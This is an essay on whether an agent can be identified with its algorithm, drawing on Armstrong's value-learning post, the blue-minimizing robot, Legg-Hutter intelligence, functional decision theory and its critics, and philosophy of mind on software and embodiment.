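# Can an Agent Be Identified with an Algorithm?

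## The claim, the objection and the reply

In artificial intelligence and related theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it: a chess program, a delivery robot, a person. Theorists often describe an agent by its algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that leads from the information to the action, and leave out the machine or body that carries it out. This lets them reason about a robot and a simulation of it in the same terms, but it leaves open whether the agent is the algorithm or a physical thing that has an algorithm, along with a weight, a temperature and a serial number.

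The question comes up in value learning, the attempt to work out what a person or a machine wants from how it behaves. Stuart Armstrong (2016) took a position on it in *An algorithm with preferences*, a very short post published on the forum LessWrong on 15 November 2016. An almost identical copy went up on 2 June 2017 and drew no comments. A commenter on the 2016 post raised an objection in three sentences, and Armstrong wrote an even shorter reply.

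### A robot with no goal in its code

Armstrong tied his post to an older example, Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. Its whole program is a short loop: move forward a set distance, sweep the camera, average the red, green and blue values of the pixels, and if the blue value passes a threshold, stop and fire at the part of the scene the blue came from, then move on.

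Anyone watching would say that the robot exists to destroy blue things, and might guess at a reason (perhaps a surgeon uses it on cancer cells marked with blue dye). Alexander gives two cases that don't fit this description. In the first, a grey projector in one room projects a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires through the hologram on every visit and never at the projector, although destroying the projector would reduce the amount of blue. In the second, somebody puts a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot then shoots yellow things and doesn't try to remove the lens. Adding a module with human-level intelligence, even one that understands holograms perfectly, changes none of this behaviour as long as the module doesn't affect the robot's control loop.

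Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had the goal of getting rid of blue things, it was whoever commissioned the robot. One could revise the description of the robot's goal, for example to "minimise whatever registers as blue in the current visual system, holograms excepted", but Alexander regards that as overfitting a curve.

In this example, the *algorithm* is the loop, considered apart from any machine that carries it out. According to an essay in Communications of the ACM, even a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, may implement an algorithm but isn't one, because it is a static list of components, whereas an algorithm is imperative and specifies what to do. *Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and an algorithm that the system carries out. This particular circuit board, camera and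 turret implement the loop, but quite different parts could implement it too.

A *policy* specifies less than an algorithm. It is the function from what the robot has observed to what the robot does, however the robot computes it, so different algorithms can share one policy. Wei Dai gave an example in the comments under *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*. A second robot models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and assigns negative value to blue cells. This robot plans and has something like a goal in its code, but by stipulation it behaves exactly as the first robot does, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. The two robots have the same policy and different algorithms.

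*Input and output channels* are the routes by which a model of an agent lets the environment affect the agent and the agent affect the environment. For the blue-shooting robot, the natural choice is pixel values as input and movement and laser fire as output. But the robot also has effects that no line of its loop describes. Its motors warm the air, it presses on the floor and it casts a shadow. It probably also hums, emits a little radio noise and gets in people's way.

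Finally, the *boundary* is the chosen division of the world into entity and environment. With the inverting lens, the robot's policy depends on this choice, even though the glass and wiring stay the same. If the lens counts as part of the environment, the robot's input is the light that reaches the camera, and its policy is still to fire at what registers blue. If the lens counts as part of the robot, the input is the light that reaches the lens, and the robot has a new policy, to fire at yellow.

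### From zero variables to one

*An algorithm with preferences* starts with an entity $H$ that follows an algorithm $al_H$, and defines three things:

- What $H$ *does* is its actions or outputs in the environment.
- What $H$ *is* is $al_H$.
- What $H$ *wants* is an interpretation of what $H$ does, and possibly of what $H$ is, which produces a reward function to match its preferences.

A reward function scores outcomes or actions and represents what an agent wants. Armstrong also allows a utility function in this role. The robot's doing is its rolling, sweeping and firing, and its being is the loop. Its wanting is whatever reward function an interpreter manages to fit to these, so it comes from the interpreter's work and can't be found just by inspecting the robot.

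Armstrong thinks that people who work on value learning tend to overlook the step of writing an entity as a procedure plus a goal, because they take it in their opening sentence. They begin with something like "$H$ is a boundedly rational agent that maximises $u$", where a boundedly rational agent is one that does as well as its limited time and computing power allow. They have then already written the entity in the one-variable form $al_H(u)$, a procedure with a slot for what the entity wants, filled by $u$. Plain $al_H$ has zero variables, like the robot's loop. The loop contains a number, the blue threshold, but nothing in the loop marks it as part of a goal, and it might just as well be a correction for a cheap camera.

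Armstrong's example of the one-variable form is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal set-up in which a machine must infer a person's values from their behaviour. A parameter $\theta$ encodes the values. The person observes $\theta$ and then follows $al_H(\theta)$, so the model's designer has built in an objective fact about what the person wants. Armstrong adds that knowing $al_H(\cdot)$, the procedure with $\theta$ left unspecified, helps an observer deduce what the person wants, while knowing only the joint $al_H(\theta)$ does not.

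Suppose an observer knows that the person picks the option $\theta$ ranks highest nine times in ten and makes a mistake the rest of the time. Every choice the person makes is then evidence about $\theta$. Suppose instead that the observer has only the filled-in procedure, as one undivided block of code. The observer can predict every choice in every situation, but can't tell which parts of the code express the person's values and which produce mistakes. A choice of tea over coffee could reflect a preference for tea, or a mistake by someone who prefers coffee.

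An interpreter of a real person or robot is in the second observer's position. Nobody hands over the slot. The interpreter begins with $al_H$ and has to construct a slotted procedure and a value for the slot such that

$$al_H = al_H^i(u_i).$$

The index $i$ is there because Armstrong allows for more than one answer (he later helped prove that there is always more than one).

In the robot's case, suppose $u$ is "fewer blue objects in the world" and the slotted procedure skilfully pursues whatever goal is in its slot. Together they give a machine that shoots the projector. The robot's actual loop never does that, so the equation fails. If $u$ stays the same but the procedure is a worse one, which takes whatever registers as blue for a blue object and assumes that a laser shot will remove it, the behaviour matches, even with the holograms and the lens. This is more or less Wei Dai's grid robot.

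However, it isn't obvious that the equation now holds, because Armstrong doesn't settle what the equals sign means. The grid robot's planning counts as a rewriting of a loop that never plans if the two sides need only choose the same action in every case, but not if they must go through the same steps. On the first, looser reading, his interpreter needs only the robot's policy, and "what $H$ is" tells it little about "what $H$ wants" that it couldn't already learn from what $H$ does. Armstrong's wording allows this, since he describes interpreting what $H$ does and only "possibly" what it is.

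Alexander and Armstrong agree on how the robot works. Alexander says it isn't minimising anything and that talk of its goal confuses levels. Armstrong treats a goal as something an interpreter constructs, and wants the interpreter to do this openly.

### "Just one aspect of the thing"

The commenter on *An algorithm with preferences* objected to the middle definition, arguing that if $H$ is an entity, then $H$ is not an algorithm. In the commenter's view, the algorithm is "just one aspect of the thing", and any entity affects its environment in many ways unrelated to any algorithm it has.

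The commenter makes two objections. The first is that a robot and a loop are different kinds of thing. Unlike a loop, a robot has a location and a mass, and it can rust. The second is that a list of the robot's outputs leaves out some of its effects, such as warming the air and pressing on the floor. The commenter offers the second objection as another way to see the first. The implied argument seems to be that if the robot were nothing more than its loop, everything the robot did would trace back to the loop, and not everything does.

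The two complaints can still be separated. If the robot were sealed in a box that let out only laser light, the complaint about effects would lose most of its force, but the robot would still be a machine. Conversely, someone can accept that the robot is a physical object and still hold that all its important effects go through the laser and the wheels. The commenter gives no examples of other effects, but some would depend on the algorithm and others would not. The robot weighs the same whatever program it runs, but the heat from its motors depends on how often the program moves them, even though no line of the loop mentions heat.

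The complaint about effects also applies to Armstrong's definition of doing, where he wrote "actions/outputs in the environment". "Outputs" could mean everything the robot causes, including the shadow, or only what passes through its output channels, which would exclude the shadow but require someone to specify which channels those are.

The commenter did not dispute that the entity has an algorithm. In writing "any algorithm which it has", the commenter assumed that there is some fact about which procedure a physical thing is following.

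Armstrong replies, "Yeah," and says that he isn't much attached to his definitions of doing and being, that "you can restrict down to the entity itself if you want", and that he cares about wanting. This friendly concession is slightly odd because, according to the commenter, the entity itself affects its environment in ways unrelated to any algorithm. Restricting attention to the entity doesn't exclude those effects unless "the entity" means something narrower than the physical machine, and Armstrong doesn't explain what should be restricted, or to what.

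Armstrong's relaxed attitude is partly justified. He defined wanting as an interpretation of doing and perhaps of being, so any looseness in those two definitions also makes the definition of wanting loose. Suppose heat counts among the robot's outputs. Then "keeps the room warm" is a candidate for what the robot wants, and it fits the record somewhat better than "gets rid of blue things", because holograms have never stopped the robot from warming a room. Any sensible interpreter would reject this candidate, but only by first deciding which effects count, and the three definitions don't supply that decision. Armstrong can fairly reply that the decision doesn't help much. Even if everyone agrees that the channels are the laser and the wheels, the interpreter still has a loop with no slot and no agreed way to cut one.

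### Three things that "is" can mean

Much of the disagreement depends on what "is" means in "what $H$ is is $al_H$". Armstrong's wording suggests three different claims within a few lines. He introduces $H$ as an entity that *follows* an algorithm, then defines what $H$ *is* as that algorithm, and shortly afterwards speaks of *writing the entity as* $al_H(u)$.

Read literally, the sentence means that $H$ and $al_H$ are the same thing, so whatever is true of one must be true of the other. It would follow, strangely, that two identically built robots running the same loop are both identical to the loop, and so to each other, even if one is at work and the other has been thrown away. Someone can accept the algorithmic picture without accepting this. Steven Byrnes argues in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* (amended February 2026) that the mind is part of an algorithm which the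 brain runs, but he also points out that a silicon chip running quicksort (a standard procedure for sorting lists) does not thereby become quicksort. The commenter's complaint about kinds is directed at this claim of identity, and it looks right.

A weaker claim is that $H$ *runs* $al_H$. The commenter could accept this, and came close to saying it. The claim needs an account of implementation, and the simplest comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, whom Schweizer credits with a "very straightforward and elegant" version. On this account, a physical system performs a computation if and only if there is a suitable mapping between the system's physical states and the formal procedure. The blue-shooting robot may not need such an account, since a programmer wrote the loop first and somebody then built a machine to carry it out. But Armstrong's $H$ is often a human being, and nobody wrote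 the human's loop. A reader of Byrnes's essay raised this difference between brains and adding machines. Byrnes answered that nobody designed the eye from an optics textbook either, yet the principles in the textbook still explain how the eye forms an image. That is a decent reason to expect that there is an algorithm to find in the brain, but an interpreter would still need a way to recognise the right one.

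The remaining claim is that $al_H$ is an adequate *description* of $H$ for some purpose. Byrnes has a version of this claim too. He estimates that only about 0.2% of the neurons in the human central nervous system, mostly some 200 million cells in the retinas, handle physical input from and output to the rest of the body. He claims that one could in principle throw away the other 99.8%, connect what remains by radio to a fast enough computer running the right program, and end up with a person just as competent and as genetically fit as before. This would not work for a spleen, because a program cannot filter blood.

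Byrnes limits the claim to two purposes, competence and fitness. In a footnote he acknowledges that the brain also produces heat and that its weight adds force to a head-butt. A skull with a radio in it would presumably be lighter, so the algorithm would be a poor description of the brain for a study of head-butting. If he is right, it would still be a very good one for predicting what a person will say.

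Armstrong is trying to find out what $H$ wants, which is harder than predicting what $H$ will do. The loop is all anyone needs to predict where the blue-shooting robot will fire while its battery lasts, but someone could know every line of the loop and still not know what the robot wants.

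## The view that an agent is its algorithm

Armstrong gave no argument for defining an entity as its algorithm, and he dropped the definition as soon as someone questioned it. Other theorists rely on the idea more. Some build it into the mathematics of ideal agents, and some need it to work out what a rational person should do when a copy of that person faces the same choice.

### Agents without bodies

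The best-known mathematical theory of ideal agents does not include the agent's body. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter published it in 2000, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) derived from it a measure of intelligence for both humans and machines. Legg and Hutter had surveyed some 70 informal definitions of intelligence and, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), concluded that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To express this mathematically, they needed a definition of an agent that fits both people and programs.

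*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015) gives a version without randomness. On each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation, which includes a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. An environment is any Turing machine that takes the list of actions so far and computes the next observation. An agent is any function that takes the list of observations so far and returns an action, and the theory includes nothing else about the agent.

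To score an agent $A$, add up the rewards it collects in an environment $M$ and call the total $R_M(A)$. Leave out any environment in which some agent's total could exceed 1. The Legg–Hutter score is then

$$LH(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, R_M(A),$$

where $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits needed to specify $M$ to a fixed universal computer. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, an appeal that *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects, but someone could change the weights and keep the same definition of an agent.

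Hutter's theory began with an agent called AIXI. It gives every computable environment a starting probability by the same simplicity rule and discards the environments that its observations rule out. It then takes the first step of the sequence of actions with the highest expected reward up to a fixed horizon. AIXI is the most intelligent agent by this measure, but no computer could run it.

The last point is a problem for anyone who cites this theory in support of Armstrong's definition, because if no computer can run AIXI, then AIXI has no algorithm and can't be identical to one. Legg and Hutter use "agent" to mean a policy. The blue-shooting robot and Wei Dai's grid robot, which plans, always act alike, so in this theory they are a single agent with a single score. *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (2023) writes the agent as $\pi$, the usual symbol for a policy.

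The theory also places the goal outside the agent. Rewards arrive from the environment as part of the observation, and the same function $A$ is scored in environments that reward opposite things. Someone who knew everything about $A$ would know how it responds to rewards, but could not infer a purpose that it has in every environment. This is a serious gap when the theory is applied to Armstrong's question about what $H$ wants.

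### One choice in two rooms

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gave practical consequences to the idea that an agent is a function, which a theorist could otherwise accept as just a mathematical convenience. In this theory, a rational agent looks for the output of her decision function that would lead to the best outcome, taking into account that other bodies may be computing the same function.

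Their opening example is a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins. The twins know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. They choose in separate rooms and can't communicate. The agent's payoffs, in dollars, are:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The agent receives a million dollars if the twin cooperates, plus a thousand if the agent defects. A causal decision theorist compares acts by their effects, and the agent's act affects only the thousand. If $p$ is the probability that the twin cooperates, the agent expects $1{,}000{,}000p$ from cooperating and $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$ from defecting. The expected payoff from defecting is 1,000 dollars higher whatever $p$ is. The twin reasons the same way, so both defect and each receives 1,000 dollars.

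A functional decision theorist thinks it is a mistake to hold $p$ fixed while comparing the two acts. The agent tells herself that she and her twin follow the same course of reasoning, so it will have the same result in both rooms. Only two cells of the table are then possible, one where both cooperate and one where both defect. She gets a million in the first and a thousand in the second, so she cooperates.

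A prisoner who thinks of herself as one of two bodies ends up 999,000 dollars poorer than one who thinks of herself as the procedure that both bodies follow. This is probably the best practical reason anyone has given for identifying an agent with its algorithm.

However, evidential decision theory gives the same advice without mentioning procedures. An evidential decision theorist picks the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen. Here that act is cooperating, because if she cooperates, her twin almost certainly has too. She would cooperate even with a poor copy, as long as it matched her choice more than 50.05% of the time.

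Yudkowsky and Soares need the shared function to distinguish correlations that should affect a decision from those that shouldn't. They use an old example in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, a fatal cancer. Smoking would be evidence of the lesion, so the evidential theorist gives up a harmless pleasure without improving her health. The functional theorist smokes, because the lesion isn't computing her decision and so whether she has it doesn't depend on what she decides.

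Yudkowsky and Soares use calculators to distinguish what they call subjunctive dependence from coincidence. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world add 6288 and 1048, both must show 7336, even if their designs differ, because both answers depend on the same function. This relation is subjunctive dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours are not related in this way, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

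The other system can also be a predictor's model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 99% of the time has put a million dollars in a closed box if and only if the predictor expected the agent to leave behind a thousand dollars in plain view. A functional theorist leaves the thousand, because the predictor's accurate model of the theorist is in effect a twin.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

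This advice works only if there is a fact about whether the twin, or the model in the predictor's head, computes what the agent computes. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies that there is such a fact. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. For 2 + 3, the ordinary calculator shows 5 and the foreign one shows −5.

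If a minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so it runs a different algorithm. If people there instead put a minus sign in front of positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill, a philosopher, says there are only two physical processes here and "no deeper fact" about whether they run the same algorithm. He draws the same conclusion about the predictor. On one reading of her symbols, she ran the agent's algorithm, so the agent should leave the thousand. On another, she didn't, so the agent should take it. The choice of reading is arbitrary, so the theory gives no definite advice. MacAskill adds that most accounts of implementation allow a single physical process to run a great many algorithms at once, which is what the triviality arguments rest on.

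Abram Demski, who defends this family of decision theories, conceded in the comments that the indeterminacy is a big challenge. He also said that he needs a fact about which algorithm a thing runs anyway. In his view, whether an organism is suffering depends on which computations are going on in it, so someone who denies such facts must give up a computational theory of mind. This raises the price of MacAskill's position for anyone who holds such a theory, but it doesn't show that the facts exist, and a reader who never thought that suffering was a computation loses nothing. Demski agrees that a successful account must not find nearly every algorithm in nearly every process. (Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is one later attempt to say which programs the universe runs.)

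Another commenter under MacAskill's post thought the calculators were a bad example because they are plainly isomorphic, meaning that each output of one corresponds to exactly one output of the other. If a simulation of the agent answers in French, the agent can still work out what follows if she says "one-box" and the simulation says "une boîte". The two also differ in weight, speed and power consumption. The commenter would take these differences into account if the problem made them matter, but in Newcomb's problem they don't.

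Some defenders of the theory accept that the calculators run different algorithms but deny that this matters. Each machine has a part that adds, and its display depends on that part, so anyone who sees 5 on one knows that the other shows −5. This holds whatever the minus sign means to people abroad.

These replies seem enough to deal with the minus sign. A prisoner needs to know how her twin's act varies with hers and what the prison does with each act. If her form has a box to tick for "cooperate" and her twin's has a box to tick for "defect", she should take that into account, but the prison's rules determine what each tick leads to. Nobody has to decide whether two prisoners with different forms are running "the same algorithm".

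The replies still rely on a supposition that is hard to make sense of. The agent has to imagine that her function returns "defect" when it in fact returns "cooperate", but a function cannot return a different value for the same input, just as 6288 and 1048 cannot have a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning, but note that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions. Levinstein and Soares (2020) say in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full version of the theory will need "a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals and algorithmic similarity". The philosopher Alexander Kocurek argues that the problem arises only under a fairly strong assumption that rarely fits human agents but may fit artificial ones.

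### The body that burns

Another of MacAskill's cases is a stronger objection to the idea that a person should choose as if she were a procedure. An agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. Right is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, ran a simulation of the agent and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor left a note explaining her prediction that the agent would take Right.

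Functional decision theory implies that the agent should take Left. If her function returned "Left", it would also have done so in the simulation, so there would be no bomb and she would save 100 dollars. MacAskill thinks no acceptable theory could imply that she should burn to death when she can see exactly what each box will do to her.

Demski answers that, given the setup, procedures that return "Left" do better than procedures that return "Right", with odds of a trillion trillion to one. He compares complaining about the one bad case to a gambler complaining about a good bet after losing it. That seems right as an assessment of procedures, but the woman in front of the boxes could reply that she is the one who will burn.

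Another commenter on MacAskill's post identifies what the two sides disagree about. The commenter discusses the closely related updateless decision theory, in which an agent ranks whole histories of the world without a pointer to which person in a history is "me". Such an agent has to be altruistic towards her copies. Humans plausibly have selfish values that need the pointer, so the commenter considers its absence a problem in a theory for humans, but not in a theory for an AI designed without such values.

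The pointer matters to whether an agent is her algorithm, because the algorithm alone doesn't contain it. Two bodies can both run the procedure "protect whoever is running this", but the procedure doesn't determine which of them gets protected. So the algorithm leaves out something a selfish agent needs in order to choose.

MacAskill himself proposes using causal decision theory to judge acts and characters separately. Defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person one is. Demski thinks this is close to his own view, because if one may evaluate acts and characters, one may also evaluate "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". *Functional Decision Theory* would then be a theory about what to evaluate, and a person could follow it without believing that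 she is an algorithm. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) assumes even less, claiming that something like cooperation with one's past self yields the same recommendations.

### Agents that never get anywhere

Another reason to look beyond the body, besides choice, is that an agent can apparently lose all influence on the world and still be an agent. Suppose a computer runs a program that models the world, ranks possible outcomes and selects the action predicted to lead to the best one. Someone then cuts every data cable, so that no information gets in or out. The computer no longer steers anything towards an outcome, but it is still computing how to reach the one its program ranks highest, and it seems odd to say that it stopped being an agent when the cables were cut.

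Isolation is the most extreme way for the program to fail, but there are others. It might receive plenty of information but none about the things it ranks. Its models might be too crude for its world. An opponent might work out its goal and always bring about the opposite. A purely behavioural definition counts something as an agent only if it successfully steers its surroundings, so it rules out unsuccessful agents. Anyone who thinks these programs are all agents needs a definition based on how they work inside.

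The Legg–Hutter definition handles some of these failures, because a function that loses to one opponent may still score well across all the other environments. It can't handle the cut cables, because a machine with no outputs has an empty policy. A sealed chess program therefore has the same policy as a sealed payroll program, though their algorithms still differ. This is the only case where identifying an agent with its algorithm, as Armstrong does, is clearly better than identifying it with its policy.

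Somebody who prefers policies could answer that the sealed computer has the policy it would have if the cables were repaired. Participants in a 2009 LessWrong discussion had already noticed a problem with this kind of answer. One compared a tree with a person who has just died in 3000 BC, when no doctor could help. Neither will pursue anything again. We can imagine the person recovering and pursuing goals again, but we can also imagine something turning the tree into a goal-seeker. The only obvious reason to count the first change and not the second is that the person's brain already contains most of what is needed. Another participant said that, until the brain decays, the person's algorithm could in theory still be retrieved from it.

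That participant had defined an agent as an algorithm that takes an input, evaluates several possible outputs, and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences. The agent "could" produce any output it considers, and it "should" produce the one that best satisfies its preferences. By this definition, the grid robot is an agent, but the blue-shooting robot is not, because its loop never considers an alternative. A planet isn't an agent either, since it doesn't evaluate other orbits before following its own.

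A sceptic in the discussion asked why we shouldn't say that the planet prefers to minimise a certain quantity, since physicists can describe its motion as minimising it. The reply was that many different quantities, under different constraints, give the same orbit, and nothing marks one of them as the planet's preference. The planet may even want to be a whale but be unable to become one, and its orbit would be the same. This is a good argument against inferring preferences from behaviour, but it doesn't explain how to infer them from internal workings. When the participant who proposed the definition said that a brain "clearly" carries out such a computation and a tree does not, another participant admitted to not knowing how to make that judgment precise.

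### Being an algorithm and running one

The Legg–Hutter theory requires only that a function from observations to actions is enough for scoring an agent, so it doesn't depend on Armstrong's sentence being literally true. Astronomers similarly treat planets as points when they calculate orbits, without concluding that planets have no size. Soares himself says the simplification fails wherever the world doesn't divide cleanly into agent and environment, because the score is then undefined. This happens in his game where the heat an agent gives off can destroy its prize.

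Yudkowsky and Soares write that both prisoners *implement* the decision function, and they state in a footnote that they remain agnostic about what computations are. Their example would make little sense if the agent were identical to the function. The twins would then be the same agent, and when one twin defects and the other cooperates, that agent would receive both 1,001,000 dollars and nothing, according to the table. The dilemma requires two people with separate winnings. For the argument to work, their choices must depend on something they share.

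For the sealed computer, a policy is no longer enough, and the account has to specify the algorithm that this particular machine is running. It still has to include the machine, because a textbook with the same program printed in it wouldn't want anything.

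## The view that the algorithm is one aspect of a physical thing

The commenter who objected to Armstrong said that an entity and an algorithm are different kinds of thing, and that an entity has effects unrelated to its algorithm. The comment was too short to argue for either claim. A good argument supports the first claim and refutes the literal reading of Armstrong's definition. The second claim is true, but it implies less than the commenter seems to have thought.

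### Two robots and one loop

Leibniz's law is the principle that identical things share all their properties. For any property $F$,

$$x = y \;\Rightarrow\; \big(F(x) \leftrightarrow F(y)\big).$$

If the robot has even one property that its algorithm lacks, they are therefore two things. Suppose the blue-shooting robot weighs 40 kilograms and is standing in a corridor. Its loop, considered apart from any machine, has no weight or location.

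Someone who believes that the robot is the loop could answer that the loop must then weigh 40 kilograms, odd as that sounds. This answer doesn't work for the case of two robots, A and B, that run the same loop, L, when one is at work and the other has been thrown away. If A is L and B is L, then A is B, which is false. It doesn't help to say that only A is L, because nothing about A makes it a better candidate than B. This argument doesn't depend on whether algorithms have weight. It requires only that two machines can run the same algorithm, which anyone who wants to reason about a robot and a simulation of it in the same terms has already accepted.

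Now suppose an engineer overwrites L in robot A with a floor-sweeping program, S. If A was L before the change and is S after it, then the engineer has destroyed one robot and created another by changing a few thousand bytes, because L and S are different programs. The owner, seeing the same serial number on the case, would say that the same robot has been updated.

This second case is less convincing when applied to people. If someone overwrote the patterns in a woman's brain with a stranger's, her family might well say that she was gone, even though her body was still there. That gives some reason to think that a person goes where the algorithm goes. But learning to drive or forgetting her French also changes her procedures, and if every such change made a new person, she would not survive for long. Someone who identifies her with her algorithm has to explain which changes she survives.

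The same reasoning also counts against some versions of the objector's view. If the engineer replaces a wheel, the robot survives, but the original collection of parts no longer exists as a working whole. So the robot isn't that collection of parts either. Leibniz's law can be used to show that the robot is not L, but not to show what the robot is.

### One story in a thousand copies

A defender of Armstrong could concede all this about robots but say that the *agent*, or the mind, is the abstract thing, and that A and B are two copies of it. Schneider and Mandik disagree with each other about this idea in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, where they discuss it in connection with mind uploading, a hypothetical procedure that scans a brain and runs an exact software model of it on a computer.

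Pete Mandik argues that minds are abstract. If a publisher prints thousands of copies of a novel, there is still only one story. If a mind is a program, and a program is abstract in the way a story is, then a person who uploads without destroying the original brain still has only one mind, in two places. Mandik supports this by pointing out that much of our mental life is abstract. A person can want a sloop without wanting any particular sloop, and her experiences of seeing a red patch on two occasions may be exactly alike.

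These examples do little to show that thoughts and experiences are abstract. An order form for "one sloop, any make" is as general as the wish for a sloop, but the form is still a particular piece of paper. In the same way, a thought can be about no particular sloop and still occur in a particular head at a particular time. If two experiences are exactly alike, then experiences come in types, but weights come in types too, and nobody concludes from this that the robot's weight is abstract.

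Susan Schneider argues that the mind can't be a program because a program is abstract. She defines abstract things as outside space and time, unchanging and without effects. Minds change and have effects, and each of us can tell by introspection that time passes for us. So a mind is at best a "program instantiation", which is a physical object. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, Jake Sullivan tries to escape a brain tumour by uploading himself, but wakes up on the operating table, still in his old body. On Schneider's view he should have expected this, because he is a concrete thing and the upload only made a copy of him.

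Her definition of "abstract" is rather strict. By her standard, a novel isn't fully abstract because it didn't exist before its author wrote it, even though all its copies contain the same story. Perhaps minds could be like that. But even then, only the copies would have physical effects, so the loop in the abstract still couldn't shoot anything.

If we apply Schneider's distinction to Armstrong's claim, "what $H$ is is $al_H$" becomes "what $H$ is is the thing that runs $al_H$". The revised claim is true, but it adds nothing to Armstrong's starting point that $H$ is an entity that follows $al_H$.

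### Programs with a place and a weight

Piccinini argues in *The Mind as Neural Software?* that programs in ordinary computers are physical, whereas everyone discussed so far has assumed that programs are abstract. An ordinary computer contains strings of digits, which for Piccinini are physical states of a few distinguishable types. Some of these strings are instructions, and each kind of instruction causes the processor to perform a particular operation on its data. A program is a list of instructions, so it is a "(stable state of a) physical component of the computer" as well as something one can write down. Piccinini complains that philosophers have almost entirely missed this. Robert Cummins, for example, wrote in 1983 that programs "aren't causes but abstract objects or play-by-play accounts", although he later agreed in correspondence that stored programs are causes.

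If the blue-shooting robot works this way, its loop does have a location, on a memory chip. The loop is then a state of the chip, which accounts for only a few grams of the 40-kilogram robot. Piccinini thus treats the program as physical by identifying it with a state of one part of the robot.

He draws the parallel conclusion about people. If the mind is literally the software of the brain, it is a stable state of a component of the brain. A brain that is processing nothing would still have a mind as long as its programs were physically there. Piccinini finds this plausible, since people who are asleep still have minds. He doesn't claim that the mind is software. That would require the brain to store and execute programs, and only neuroscience can establish whether it does. Many calculators and neural networks compute without executing any program. Somebody could build the blue-shooting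 robot that way too, with the loop wired into its circuits, and then no component would hold the program.

In *The Existence of Software*, Steinhart makes the broader claim that all software objects are physical. On his view, a computer virus has a location and consists of mass-energy. He explains this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that can switch on or off at each tick of a clock. A cell that is on stays on only if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off comes on only if exactly three are. One small pattern, the glider, passes through four shapes and returns to the first, one cell across and one cell down from where it began, so it moves across the grid while the cells stay in place. In Steinhart's terms, the cells are hardware and the glider is software, a higher-level machine that exists in the coordinated activity of lower-level ones.

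However, a software object in this sense isn't an algorithm. Each of Steinhart's higher-level machines has a program, a position on each of two axes and a current state. Two gliders in opposite corners of the grid have the same program but are different machines, so the argument about robots A and B applies to gliders too. He also says that if the mind is the higher-level machine that the brain runs, the mind is not identical with the brain, although it can't exist without one.

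Neither philosopher restores the claim that the robot *is* its algorithm, but both could accept the commenter's phrase that the algorithm is one aspect of the thing, as long as an aspect can have a location and cause things to happen.

### What the algorithm leaves out

The argument from effects also relies on the fact that different machines can run the same algorithm. Suppose A has old, inefficient motors and B has new ones. They run the same loop through the same rooms, but A warms the rooms more, so the loop alone doesn't determine how much heat a robot gives off. The same is true of noise, weight and anything else that can vary between machines running L. The algorithm is therefore not a complete description of the robot.

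The robot may still be running an algorithm. In the same way, a violinist is still playing a sonata when she sweats and makes the floorboards creak, even though the score includes neither.

It also doesn't follow that the robot's wants must lie in something the algorithm leaves out. The creaking is no evidence that the violinist wants the floor to creak. It would be evidence if she moved about until she found a loose board, because then the creaking would affect what she did. Likewise, if the robot lingered in cold rooms until they warmed up, an interpreter would have some reason to think it wanted warmth. But lingering is behaviour, and if the loop didn't account for it, the interpreter would conclude that L was the wrong algorithm for this robot.

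Many descriptions are incomplete in the way an algorithm is. Piccinini points out that biologists and engineers describe things by their functions, which they distinguish from accidental effects such as making noise. A camshaft lifts valves, and an account of how the engine works can ignore its rattle. Ignoring the robot's hum seems justified for the same reason, provided we can tell function from accident. One standard Piccinini lists is whether an effect contributes to the goals of the system or its users. This is easy to apply to a camshaft, but Armstrong's interpreter can't apply it to $H$, because the interpreter is still trying to find out $H$'s goals. The other standards, proper functioning and relevance to somebody's perspective on the system, need a similar decision in advance.

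### Forgetting that it is a model

Alex Flint worries about people forgetting that the algorithm is only a description. He thinks the agent model, in which agent and environment exchange only observations and actions, is powerful, and he doesn't want people to give it up. But when people have only one way of looking at something, they can't easily tell which features belong to the thing and which to their way of looking. He compares them to someone who has modelled a refrigerator as an ideal heat pump so successfully that he forgets the two differ.

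The model leaves out the machinery. An engineer who thinks of her robot as a decision algorithm may put all her effort into the algorithm and neglect the sensors, which makes the whole robot fragile. A machine that applied the model to itself could also misjudge the cause of its own errors. Its commands take time to reach its wheels and sometimes go wrong. If it assumes that its actions depend only on its observations, it will attribute any difference between what it commanded and what its wheels did to something in the environment.

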